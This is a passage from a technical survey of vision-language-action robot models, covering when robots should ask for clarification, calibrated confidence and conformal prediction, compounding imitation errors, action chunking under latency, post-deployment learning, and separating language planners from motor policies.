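A VLM that serves as a planner already outputs text, so it can question a request without any added components. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested several VLMs with 6,069 requests about images from five datasets, all of which a planner should have questioned or declined. The requests included "Put the keyboard inside the cup", "Hand me my favorite drink" and, for a robot that can't smell, "Does the orange smell bad?"

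The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled only 39.0% of the bad requests correctly. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, scored 16.5%, but better prompting raised this to 93.6%. Evidently it could recognize many of the problems when prompted to look for them. However, a planner that declined everything would score 100% on these requests, so the 93.6% doesn't show that the model can tell bad requests from good ones.

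In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot has to search part of a building for an object that may not be there. Adding a "not found" output can make it give up before it has searched properly. A robot that has only looked at the table can't conclude that there is no cup in the kitchen, because the cup may be in a cupboard.

Some obstacles also come from facts the request doesn't mention. A robot told to clear a workbench may need a cloth for a coffee stain and a partner to help lift a 50 kg cable spool. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tested whether 15 language models could infer such needs from written descriptions of the surroundings. Reported success fell from 85–96% when the instruction fully specified the action to 29–53% when the action's feasibility depended on unstated facts.

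That contrast is too stark. The low range matches the scores for the hardest category, which combines teamwork with tool use and several steps. The best model reached 92.5% in the category that mainly requires an agent to notice it needs a partner.

The results for a small model are more worrying for VLAs. Training on examples raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on direct commands from 0.6% to 76.3%, but its success rate at detecting that it needed a partner rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%. π0 has a backbone of about the same size and also learns from examples of completed commands. The comparison is loose, since GroundAct has no images or motor control, but it suggests that learning to carry out commands doesn't teach a model to detect when a command requires more than direct execution.

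### When asking is worth it

A robot that can ask still has to decide when to do so. Let $p$ be the probability that its best guess is right, $M$ the cost of a mistake and $Q$ the cost of a question. If the answer always settles the matter, asking costs $Q$ and acting costs $(1-p)M$ on average. The robot should therefore act without asking only if

$$(1-p)\,M < Q, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{Q}{M}$$

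Suppose the robot is 70% confident that the speaker means the blue cup, and a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a question. Acting has a 30% chance of being a mistake, so on average it is three times as bad as asking, and the robot should ask. It should act only if its confidence is above 90%.

The right choice depends on the stakes as well as the robot's confidence. If bringing the wrong cup is only twice as bad as asking, the confidence needed to act without asking falls to 50%, and the robot should bring the blue one. If bringing the wrong vial is 10,000 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 99.99%. When someone says "hurry" and a child is nearby, the robot may not need to ask. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down and has a 1% chance of happening at full speed, the expected harm from hurrying is 10 times that from slowing down, so the robot should slow down.

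### Why the confidence has to be calibrated

The rule works only if the robot's confidence is calibrated, so that guesses made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. If the robot's confidence is 95% when it is right only 70% of the time, it will act and incur an average penalty of 3, when the penalty for asking would have been 1.

A VLA doesn't provide a suitable probability for its movements. A developer could sample 20 action chunks and count how many head for each cup, but this measures what the policy tends to do, which may not be what the user meant. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0 would have looked almost certain by this measure even though it was reaching for the wrong place.

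*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that addresses this problem for language-model planners. The language model lists several possible next steps, such as "pick up the blue cup" and "pick up the red cup", and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't require the scores to be calibrated.

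The developers first collect $N$ example situations $x_i$ in which they know the right step $y_i$. If $c(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in step $y$, they compute an error score for each example:

$$s_i = 1 - c(y_i \mid x_i)$$

They choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$ and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. In a new situation, the planner keeps every step with enough confidence:

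$$C(x) = \{\, y : c(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If only one step remains in the set of candidates, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help. The set contains the right step with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.8, the planner keeps every step with a confidence of at least 0.2. With confidences of 0.7 for the blue cup and 0.25 for the red one, it would keep both, so the robot would ask which one to use. With 0.9 and 0.06, it would keep only the blue cup, and the robot would not ask. If the model's scores are poor, the sets of kept steps become larger and the robot asks more often, but the guarantee still holds.

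The guarantee holds on average over situations like the examples, so it may fail in a different kind of kitchen. It also counts all mistakes equally, so the developers have to choose a lower error rate where mistakes are more serious. And it covers only the planner's choice, so it doesn't prevent the policy from reaching for the red cup after the planner has correctly picked the blue one.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try to reduce the number of questions the robot asks by giving the planner examples of reasoning about uncertain requests before it chooses a step. This improves its scores, so the sets can be smaller for the same guarantee.

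### Can models tell that a request is unclear?

A robot could also use a separate detector to decide when to ask for clarification. Ambi3D tests this with about 22,000 instructions for 703 indoor scenes, just over half of them ambiguous. Without training on the task, most models heavily favored either "clear" or "ambiguous" as their answer. Robin3D accepted 94.0% of the clear instructions but flagged only 7.0% of those with unclear referents. LLaVA-Video flagged 90.4% of the instructions with unclear referents, but also about 80% of the clear ones.

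Ding and colleagues' system, AmbiVer, gathers views of each candidate object and a map of the room before a VLM decides whether the instruction is clear. It was right 66.2% of the time without training. Ordinary models improved a great deal when trained on examples. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had classified almost every instruction as clear, reached 82.8% on scenes held back from training. This suggests that much of the original failure came from a lack of training on the task.

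Cecchinato and colleagues found that how often a model detects an ambiguous instruction depends on the kind of ambiguity. They paired 480 images with instructions in Japanese, a language in which speakers often leave out the object and say just "pass". Qwen3-VL detected every instruction with an omitted object and 96.7% of those with an unclear pronoun, but only 32.8% of those that named an object when the picture showed several of that kind. A model can detect an omitted word from the sentence alone, but it has to check the picture as well to detect that several objects fit the instruction.

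*CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) looks for this second kind of ambiguity in the model's attention maps. When the instruction mentions "the apple" and there are two, attention from the words to the image has two peaks. Adding "red" leaves only one peak. A small classifier that reads these maps was right 85.0% of the time on images like its training data and 73.2% on photographs from another dataset. Training the first half of the language model's layers to answer "yes" or "no" scored higher, at 91.2% and 82.6%, but the maps show which objects cause the ambiguity.

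### The cost of too many questions

A detector that flags too many clear requests can be worse than no detector. Suppose one request in ten is ambiguous between two equally likely objects, and the penalty is again 1 for a question and 10 for a mistake. Over 100 requests, a robot that never asks makes about five mistakes, for a total penalty of about 50, while a robot that always asks incurs a penalty of 100.

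With LLaVA-Video's untrained error rates, the robot would ask about 72 needless questions and incur a total penalty of about 85. With Robin3D, it would rarely ask, but it would miss so many ambiguous requests that the penalty would be about 53. Both are worse than never asking. A detector that was right 82.8% of the time on both clear and ambiguous requests would reduce the penalty to about 32. These figures depend on how common ambiguity is, and benchmarks in which half of the instructions are ambiguous make detectors look more useful than they would be in most homes.

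Training data can also cause a model to ask for clarification too often. Abrini and Chetouani point out that every conversation in InViG, a large dataset of clarifying dialogues, contains at least one question. A model trained only on these conversations always asks, even when the request is clear.

Clarifying questions are most useful for chores that depend on personal taste. In *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot asks how the user wants a desk tidied or food served, then generates an image of the result. Six participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well the image matched their intention. Images from Gemini 2.0 averaged 1.40 without clarifying questions and 2.97 when the same model was given the clarified request. The questions helped a lot, but the result was still mediocre. The study was very small and used no robot.

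### Finding the answer without asking

Often the speaker has already supplied the missing information. If someone says that the blue mug is theirs and then says "pass it", the listener can tell from the earlier remark which mug they mean. When Cecchinato and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the preceding conversation, it located the right object in 79.0% of cases, up from 63.5% with the instruction alone. Accuracy rose by 60.3 points to 84.5% when the instruction omitted the object, but by only 6.9 points to 62.1% when there were several objects of the same kind.

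The gain comes from the content of the conversation. Replacing it with irrelevant dialogue removed nearly all the benefit for ambiguous requests, while shuffling the turns did little harm. A VLA that receives only the latest sentence can't use earlier remarks, so a system that asks a good question must also pass the answer to the policy.

A demonstration can also fill in what the words leave out. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) consider a user who says "Stay away" without saying from what, and shows the robot how to carry a mug. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one. If the user's path curves around a laptop, the model infers that the robot should stay away from the laptop. If the path avoids several things, the model keeps every explanation that fits.

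## Why does a changing world break a mapping that worked in training?

Even a clear request can call for a different movement a second later. Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup, and a child slides the cup across the table while the arm is reaching for it. The request still refers to the same cup, but the movement that suited the previous camera image would now miss it.

Nonstationarity is change over time in the environment, the robot or the inputs it meets, so that past data no longer describe the present. Discussions of it often run four things together:

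- Variety between scenes: one kitchen has a wooden table and the next a glass one, though neither changes while the robot works.
- Motion within a task: the cup slides, or a person reaches in.
- Slow drift: someone bumps the camera, a joint wears, or the household buys new mugs.
- Shift that the robot causes by its own errors: the gripper nudges the bowl into a position that no demonstrator produced.

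The learned mapping from images and words to movements isn't wrong in every case, so the remedies differ. If the cup slides to a place the demonstrations covered, the policy already has a suitable response, and the robot only has to look again in time. After someone bumps the camera, the same image requires a different movement. If a camera one meter from the table turns by 2°, everything in view appears to move by about 3.5 cm. A policy that converts positions in the image into places on the table will miss by that much, and more recordings from the old viewpoint won't help. A policy that compares the cup with the gripper in the same image would be affected less, since both appear to move.

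A robot can also compensate for wear by looking again after each movement. If its arm covers only 90% of each commanded distance, a 20 cm reach ends 2 cm short, and a second movement reduces the gap to 2 mm. But this works only if the policy responds correctly to being 2 cm short, and a careful demonstrator may never have shown it that situation.

### How small errors grow

A robot's own errors can take it into unfamiliar situations even if nothing else in the world changes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ on each step while it remains in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, one mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is a mistake too. The chance that the policy has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is at most $t\varepsilon$. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is therefore

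$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound on the expected number of mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length when mistakes compound in this way. With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per step and a task of $T = 100$ steps, a policy would make one mistake on average if its mistakes had no later effects. With compounding, the bound is 100 mistakes, which is no limit because the task has only 100 steps. The worst case described here gives about 37 mistakes on average.

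The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to undo. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost of an expert who then takes over, the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 5$, the bound in the example is 5. But $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, which ordinary demonstrations don't cover. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data by letting the policy act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adding the answers to the training data and repeating.

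Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under plain imitation, the gap between policy and expert can grow linearly with task length rather than quadratically. This holds when training maximizes the log-probability of a deterministic expert's actions and the policy uses the same weights at every step. They assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, they scaled the rewards so that length alone couldn't widen the gap, and found that it didn't grow on longer tasks.

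### Why continuous movements are harder to imitate

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that results like Foster and colleagues' depend on a kind of exact match with the expert that continuous actions rule out. A robot arm never moves exactly as far as the demonstrator's did, whereas a language model can choose the same word as the expert.

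For some systems, the ratio of the error during execution to the error on the demonstrations provably grows exponentially with the length of the task. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, for instance, one millimeter becomes 12 cm after 50 steps. The error can grow this way even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections steady that system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert.

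The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, either deterministically or with noise that doesn't depend on the state, so it doesn't apply to every modern VLA. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies did better than a simple network on their difficult example, and that executing actions in chunks helped further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially.

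Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunks help in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Many robots have a fast low-level controller that holds the arm to its commanded position, so small deviations shrink without the policy's help. A policy that reacts at every step can undo this by responding badly to each deviation. A long enough chunk gives the deviation time to fade before the policy reacts again. For less stable systems, they propose adding noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include corrections. Their analysis assumes that the policy knows the full state of the system, so it doesn't cover camera errors or objects that move by themselves.

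Actual VLAs are sensitive to errors in movement. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the actions of several models on LIBERO. Noise of 2.5% of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% the model failed completely. They attribute this to compounding errors and call action the most fragile part of the system. The collapse fits that explanation, but constant noise can also spoil a precise grasp directly. The claim that action is the most fragile part is also hard to assess, because 5% of a motor's range isn't obviously comparable with 5% of a pixel's brightness.

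### Recovery data and trial and error

Demonstrators rarely show how to recover from a mistake. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of the DROID dataset and found that only 3.68% of those recordings contained a recovery, meaning a return to an earlier, familiar situation. To collect more recoveries, they had a person watch the policy and take over when failure seemed near. The person moved the robot back to a familiar position, completed the current step and ended the recording.

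Backing out and trying again is often easier for a robot than finishing from an awkward position. When it hangs a shirt, the shirt and hanger can start in many positions, but only a narrow range counts as a shirt on a hanger. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back out, its chance of succeeding within three attempts is $1 - 0.4^3$, or 93.6%.

With five hours of data, the policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of trials, while an earlier system reached 75.0% with about 89 hours. The two systems came from different laboratories and used different robots, and in Hu and colleagues' own controlled comparison the saving in data was smaller, at least a factor of two. Their method also did better than ordinary interventions, in which the person mostly pushes the task forward, and this is good evidence that the recoveries themselves matter. The policy took no language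 instruction, though, so the result applies to the loop of acting and observing, not to language.

Reinforcement learning lets a policy learn by trial and error how to recover when something goes wrong. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* compares it with imitation learning in simulated pick-and-place tasks, using OpenVLA. Adding demonstrations stopped improving the imitation-trained policy at about 16,000. The policy trained with reinforcement learning matched that one under training conditions and did 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. It also did better when an object changed position during the trial, because it adjusted to the change, while the imitation-trained policy tended to continue as before.

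Reinforcement learning probably helped because the arm visited a much wider range of positions and angles during trial and error than the demonstrations contained. But a motion planner had produced those demonstrations, and they may have included even fewer mistakes than human ones. Reinforcement learning brought no clear advantage under changes in appearance, such as new textures. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) adds that such studies have paid less attention to how many different ways of completing a task a policy keeps, which could matter when a change in the scene blocks the usual way.

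### Acting on an old image

Action chunks limit compounding errors, but they also make the robot slower to respond to change. While π0 executes a full one-second chunk of 50 commands, an object moving at 10 cm per second travels 10 cm, which is more than enough to leave the gripper.

The time the model needs to compute a chunk adds to the delay. If $c$ is the computing time, $s$ the number of commands the robot executes from each chunk and $\Delta t$ the time per command, an object with speed $w$ can move

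$$w\,(c + s\,\Delta t)$$

between the image and the last command based on it. With $c = 0.1$ seconds, $s = 25$ and $\Delta t = 0.02$ seconds, that is 6 cm.

Executing fewer commands from each chunk helps only up to a point. If a grasp tolerates an error of 1.5 cm, the image can be at most 0.15 seconds old, which leaves time for two commands. A robot that waits for each new chunk would then move for 0.04 seconds and stand still for 0.1. Avoiding these pauses entirely would require the model to finish within a single control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable.

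A policy could also aim ahead of a moving object, but a single sharp image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. OpenVLA receives one image at a time, so it can't distinguish a sliding cup from a stationary one.

Ordinary benchmarks barely test whether a policy can handle a changing world. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that in most simulated tests of imitation learning, almost nothing moves unless the robot moves it. A policy can therefore score close to 100% even if it rarely takes in new observations.

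### Real-time chunking

A robot can avoid pauses by computing the next chunk of actions while it executes the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk goes above an obstacle and the new one goes below it, switching makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two may steer the arm into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose computing takes $d$ control steps. The robot will execute the old chunk's next $d$ commands whatever the model does, so the software fixes those and fills in the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph. Each position $i$ in a new chunk of $H$ commands has a weight $W_i$ that determines how closely it must follow the old plan:

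$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ \text{falls from 1 toward 0} & d \le i < H - s \\ 0 & i \ge H - s \end{cases}$$

With $H = 50$, $d = 6$ and $s = 25$, the first six commands are fixed, the next 19 follow the old plan less and less closely, and the last 25 are new. At each flow-matching step, the software estimates the finished chunk, $\hat A = A^\tau + (1-\tau)\,u$, and compares it with the remaining old commands $Y$. It then adjusts the predicted direction to reduce the weighted difference:

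$$\tilde u = u + \lambda\,(Y - \hat A)^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A^\tau}$$

where $\lambda$ is a capped strength. The policy needs no retraining.

Black and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking completed as much work per unit of time as before. The version that paused between chunks slowed down steadily as the delay grew, and versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so much that its safety stop cut in.

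These results show that a VLA can tolerate delay, but not that it can catch a moving cup, because the objects in the six tasks mostly stayed still until the robot touched them. The researchers also tested throwing, catching and balancing in 12 simulated tasks, where their method tolerated delay best and performed better when it computed new chunks more often. But those policies were small networks trained for each environment, without language.

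Continuity can be a disadvantage when something moves suddenly. If the cup moves, the fixed commands still lead toward its old place, and the weights keep the next commands near the old path. *FutureRTC* (2026) identifies a related mismatch: the model computes a chunk from the scene at one moment, but the robot starts to execute it later. A policy needs a newer image or a prediction to close that gap, because smooth motion doesn't remove it.

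### Words that change their reference

The instruction can also go out of date as the scene changes. Suppose two cups stand side by side, with a tray on the far right, and someone says, "Put the left cup on the tray." The robot lifts the left cup and carries it past the other one. Now the cup in the gripper is on the right, and "the left cup" describes the one still on the table. The speaker meant the cup that was on the left when they spoke, $r(l, v_0)$, but a policy that matches the words to each new image computes $r(l, v_t)$.

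The meaning of "the other one" depends on which cup the robot has already handled. If the robot has put that cup back, the current image may not show which one it was. "Again" refers to an earlier action, which the image may not show either.

A policy of the form $\pi(a \mid v, l)$ can't solve such cases by learning better. Whenever two moments have the same image, joint positions and instruction, it must respond to both in the same way. Take "shake the bottle three times." After each shake the bottle is back where it started. In the demonstrations, the person continues after the first and second shakes and stops after the third, so a policy that imitates the proportions perfectly stops one time in three. The chance that it shakes the bottle exactly three times is

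$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 15\%$$

It gets the average right and most of the individual trials wrong.

Many tasks leave visible signs of progress. If the bowl is on the plate, for example, that step is done. The policy still has to work out which part of the instruction is left to do, and π0.5 failed to do this when Xu and colleagues put two requests in one prompt. Giving the policy a record of earlier images and actions could supply the missing information. But the last movement is a very good predictor of the next, so the policy might learn the shortcut of continuing whatever it was doing.

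A person may also change the request by saying "no, the blue one" while the arm is reaching for the red cup. The new words can affect only the next chunk, so a robot that executes all 50 commands in the current chunk may continue toward the red cup for a second. Real-time chunking shortens this delay but keeps part of the old plan, which was made for the red cup.

Training data make it even harder for a robot to accept a correction during a task. Once a recorded task is under way, the image alone nearly determines the next movement, so the shortcut of relying on the scene instead of the instruction is strongest when a correction arrives. CRAFT, Yang and colleagues' method, creates the missing examples by pairing mid-task images with changed instructions. A robot that obeys its first instruction in every trial could still respond poorly to corrections, and only a test that changes the instruction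 during the movement would reveal this.

### Learning after deployment

A policy with fixed weights can respond to a new image, but it can't learn from last week's failures. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a way for a VLA to do so, called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The "advantage" of an action measures whether it made things better or worse than expected:

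$$\text{advantage} = \text{steps expected before} - (\text{steps taken} + \text{steps expected after})$$

If the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30, the advantage is 20. If it instead predicts 70, the advantage is −20. During training, the policy receives each action with a label that marks it as good or not, depending on its advantage. When the robot is operating, the software always supplies the "good" label, so the policy can learn from its failures without imitating them.

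This more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In a narrower test, the policy at first often mistakenly folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

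This is strong evidence that practice can remove errors that demonstrations leave behind. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the experiments measured improvement at set tasks, not recovery after a camera or joint had changed. RECAP also works in batches. Amin and colleagues collect data, retrain the policy and redeploy it, so if someone bumps a robot's camera, the robot keeps missing until the next round. Each round restarts from the pretrained model, which they found helps keep the policy from drifting over successive rounds. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same recipe to GR00T for humanoid robots in shops and also restarts from the pretrained model.

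To adapt faster, a robot would have to learn during deployment, which *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues. The robot would then need its own way to tell success from failure, whereas RECAP relies on people to judge the outcomes. A value function that uses the same cameras as the policy could be wrong for the same reason as the policy, and learning from it could reinforce an error such as placing the cup 3.5 cm from where it should be.

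## Does separating language from control make robots less brittle?

If the coupling of language and control makes robot models brittle, systems that separate them should fail less often, or at least fail differently. The usual approach is to put a planner above a policy, where the planner passes only a message to the policy. The planner and policy then share no weights, though the training data and the control loop can still link them.

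If language is separated from control, rewording a request should do little harm, because the planner can turn many wordings into the same message. But moving the camera should do about as much harm as before, because the policy still has to convert positions in an image into movements.

### What SayCan's controller could report

Google's SayCan, released in April 2022, was an early system of this kind. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of a spill: the language model could work out that the robot needed a rag and that a placemat would be a poor substitute. SayCan chose each step from a fixed list of skills by multiplying two estimates:

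$$k^* = \arg\max_k \; p(k \mid l)\; p(\text{success} \mid v, k)$$

The first estimate, from the language model, is how useful skill $k$ would be as the next step. The second, from the robot's side, is the chance that the skill would work from the present state. Suppose "pick up the rag" scores 0.6 for usefulness but has only a 0.1 chance of working, because no rag is in view. "Find a rag" scores 0.3 and has a 0.9 chance. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a rag first.

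SayCan's lower level gave the planner a number that could show when a step was unlikely to work. A planner that only sends text to a VLA gets no such number.

Separating language from control didn't improve the robot's movements, though. Williams writes that generating movements was the bigger bottleneck for many real tasks, and Google next trained one model, RT-2, to handle both language and control.

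### How w²VLA routes a request

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, describes w²VLA, a June 2026 design that goes further than SayCan by also separating where the robot should act from what it should do there. For complex requests, a planner (Gemini 3.1 Pro) produces a list of commands, each with one skill and one object. When a user asked for the produce on the blue plate and the contents of the mug in the bowl, the planner listed eight commands, which had the robot lift the mug by its handle before pouring.

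The policy never receives the user's sentence. A frozen VLM compares the object's name with every patch of the camera image and turns the similarities into a heatmap:

$$m = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{V e_{\text{obj}}}{\zeta}\right)$$

Here $V$ holds the vectors for the patches, $e_{\text{obj}}$ is the vector for the object's name, and $\zeta = 0.05$ controls how sharp the heatmap is. A patch with a similarity of 0.30 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.20.

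The action network starts from the robot's recent positions. It adjusts its internal state $h$ first with the heatmap and then with the skill, each time by scaling and shifting it:

$$h' = \gamma(\sigma)\odot h + \beta(\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is the information from the heatmap or the skill. The network also receives ordinary image features, but training hides them half the time. Otherwise it could learn to guess the skill from the object's appearance.

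Tsagkas and colleagues tested this on a real arm. In one scenario, the demonstrations showed the robot turning a carrot by 90° and moving a banana back by 5 cm, and in the test it had to turn the banana and move the carrot. Each trial earned one point for touching the right object, one for the right skill and one for completing the task. With the demonstrated pairs of object and skill, w²VLA and π0.5 both earned about 95% of the points across four scenarios. With the swapped pairs, w²VLA earned 91.7% and π0.5 earned 38.2%.

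π0.5 behaved roughly like a robot that always touches the right object and gets everything else wrong, which would score 33.3%. When told to turn the banana, it usually went to the banana and moved it back. The researchers had frozen π0.5's backbone and trained only its action expert, so damage to the backbone during this training can't explain the failure. The action expert learned from the demonstrations to link the banana with that movement.

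The routing alone wasn't enough either. In one scenario, w²VLA's score on swapped pairs fell from 94.4% to 58.3% when training didn't hide the image features, which was still above π0.5's 27.8%. Putting the skill before the location lowered w²VLA's score to 55.6%. These tests were small, with 16 demonstrations and six trials per pair, and a policy trained on so little data has few ways to learn that a skill can apply to more than one object.

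### Rewording does no harm, but moving the camera does

Tsagkas and colleagues also ran w²VLA on LIBERO-Plus. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of π0.5 and OTTER. OTTER keeps its VLM frozen but feeds language and image features together into one action network.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Rewording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
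| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| OTTER | 77.2 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 20.6 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 52.3 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 67.3 |

Rewording the instructions didn't lower w²VLA's score, because each new wording was turned into the same command as before, and the same input should give the same score. This result shows that the policy is protected from changes in wording, but not that a planner could handle every odd phrasing in a home. OTTER freezes its language model and still lost 56.6 points under rewording, so the protection comes from turning the sentence into a standard command rather than from freezing the language model.

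w²VLA's scores for lighting and image noise are less impressive than they look, because the model received the outlines of objects directly from the simulator. It was given them because some objects in LIBERO don't resemble their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so the frozen VLM can't find them. Fog and dim light can't degrade these outlines, since they don't come from the camera image, and π0.5 didn't receive them.

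w²VLA succeeded in only 9.8% of trials after the camera moved, even though it still received the right command and a correct outline of the target in the new image. It had learned which movement goes with each position in the image, and those pairings were correct only for the original viewpoint. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and camera calibration to express the target's location in three dimensions relative to the robot.

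With a new starting pose, w²VLA dropped 28.7 points, compared with 20.3 for π0.5. So the prediction held for rewording, but w²VLA, which separates language from control, was at least as sensitive as π0.5 to changes in geometry.

### What a short command leaves out

Whatever the planner understands reaches the robot only through the message. In the example with the mug, w²VLA had seven skills. With ten objects, it could receive at most 70 different commands. If the movement depends on the request $l$ only through the command $c$, then

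$$I(l; a \mid v) \;\le\; H(c \mid v) \;\le\; \log_2 70 \approx 6.1 \text{ bits}$$

Because of this limit, "grab the mug" and "fetch the mug" become the same short command, so the difference in wording can't disturb the movement. But a request for care can also disappear, as the soup did from π0.5's subtask, unless the developers foresee the need and add a skill for careful carrying.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) illustrates how much ordinary commands omit. Its model predicts video of a robot from a description of the action, so the description has to specify the action fully. The full descriptions are 50–100 words long and cover the viewpoint, the robot, the movement and its physical effects. Even 100 words wouldn't locate the rim of a bowl to the nearest centimeter, so a policy must still use its cameras to find the rim.

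A correct message doesn't guarantee a correct movement either. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of π0 to write a plan before it acts. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the plans were right every time, and most failures came from carrying them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese. The paper's remedy is to sample several movements, simulate the outcome of each and have a VLM choose the one whose outcome best matches the plan. This improved success on familiar tasks by 8% and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations. But it relied on running copies of the simulated scene ahead of time, which isn't possible with a real scene.

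The planner also needs information from the policy that controls the robot's movements. If the cup is slipping or heavier than expected, a policy that outputs only movements can't report it, so the planner has to detect the consequences in the camera images. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner trained partly for this. It uses video to detect when a step is finished, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. At a flow of 50 ml a second, that error amounts to about 48 ml of coffee. That may be accurate enough for deciding when to start the next step, but not for stopping a pour near the rim.

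### Pictures of the goal

π0.7's generated images can show what a short command omits. The Decoder reports that a second, smaller model produces them while the robot works, each showing how the scene should look after the next step. π0.7 also receives the subtask in words, a label for the type of motor control, and labels for the quality and speed of the movement.

The quality labels let the developers use slow or failed demonstrations without teaching the robot to imitate them as if they were good. As they added more lower-quality data, the model kept improving with the labels but got worse without them. A single π0.7 model matched the specialized versions of π\*0.6 at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

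A goal image still leaves out force, timing and anything hidden from the camera. A picture of a closed jar doesn't show how tightly to turn the lid. The image can also be wrong, for example by showing the gripper in a position that the arm can't reach. The policy has no way to report that a position is unreachable, so the image generator can only respond to the next camera picture, which shows the arm stopped short.

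π0.7 isn't a clean test of separation, because its action expert also reads the backbone's internal representations, so the images are only a second route for information about the goal.

### Explanations tied to the next action

*ARC* (October 2026) gives the policy a written explanation of its next action. Each explanation, or trace, has seven parts: the present state, a cause, a possible consequence, the intended effect, the action, something to avoid and whether the task is complete. *ARC* generates traces automatically for about 75,000 existing demonstrations and fine-tunes two policies on them.

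The traces raised the success rate of π0.5 from 28.0% to 45.3% on RoboLab-120, and that of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world-action model, from 36.8% to 48.8%. On real robots, π0.5's success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain these gains, because Cosmos3-Nano-Policy trained with traces matched the final performance of the version trained without them in about a quarter as many updates, then continued to improve.

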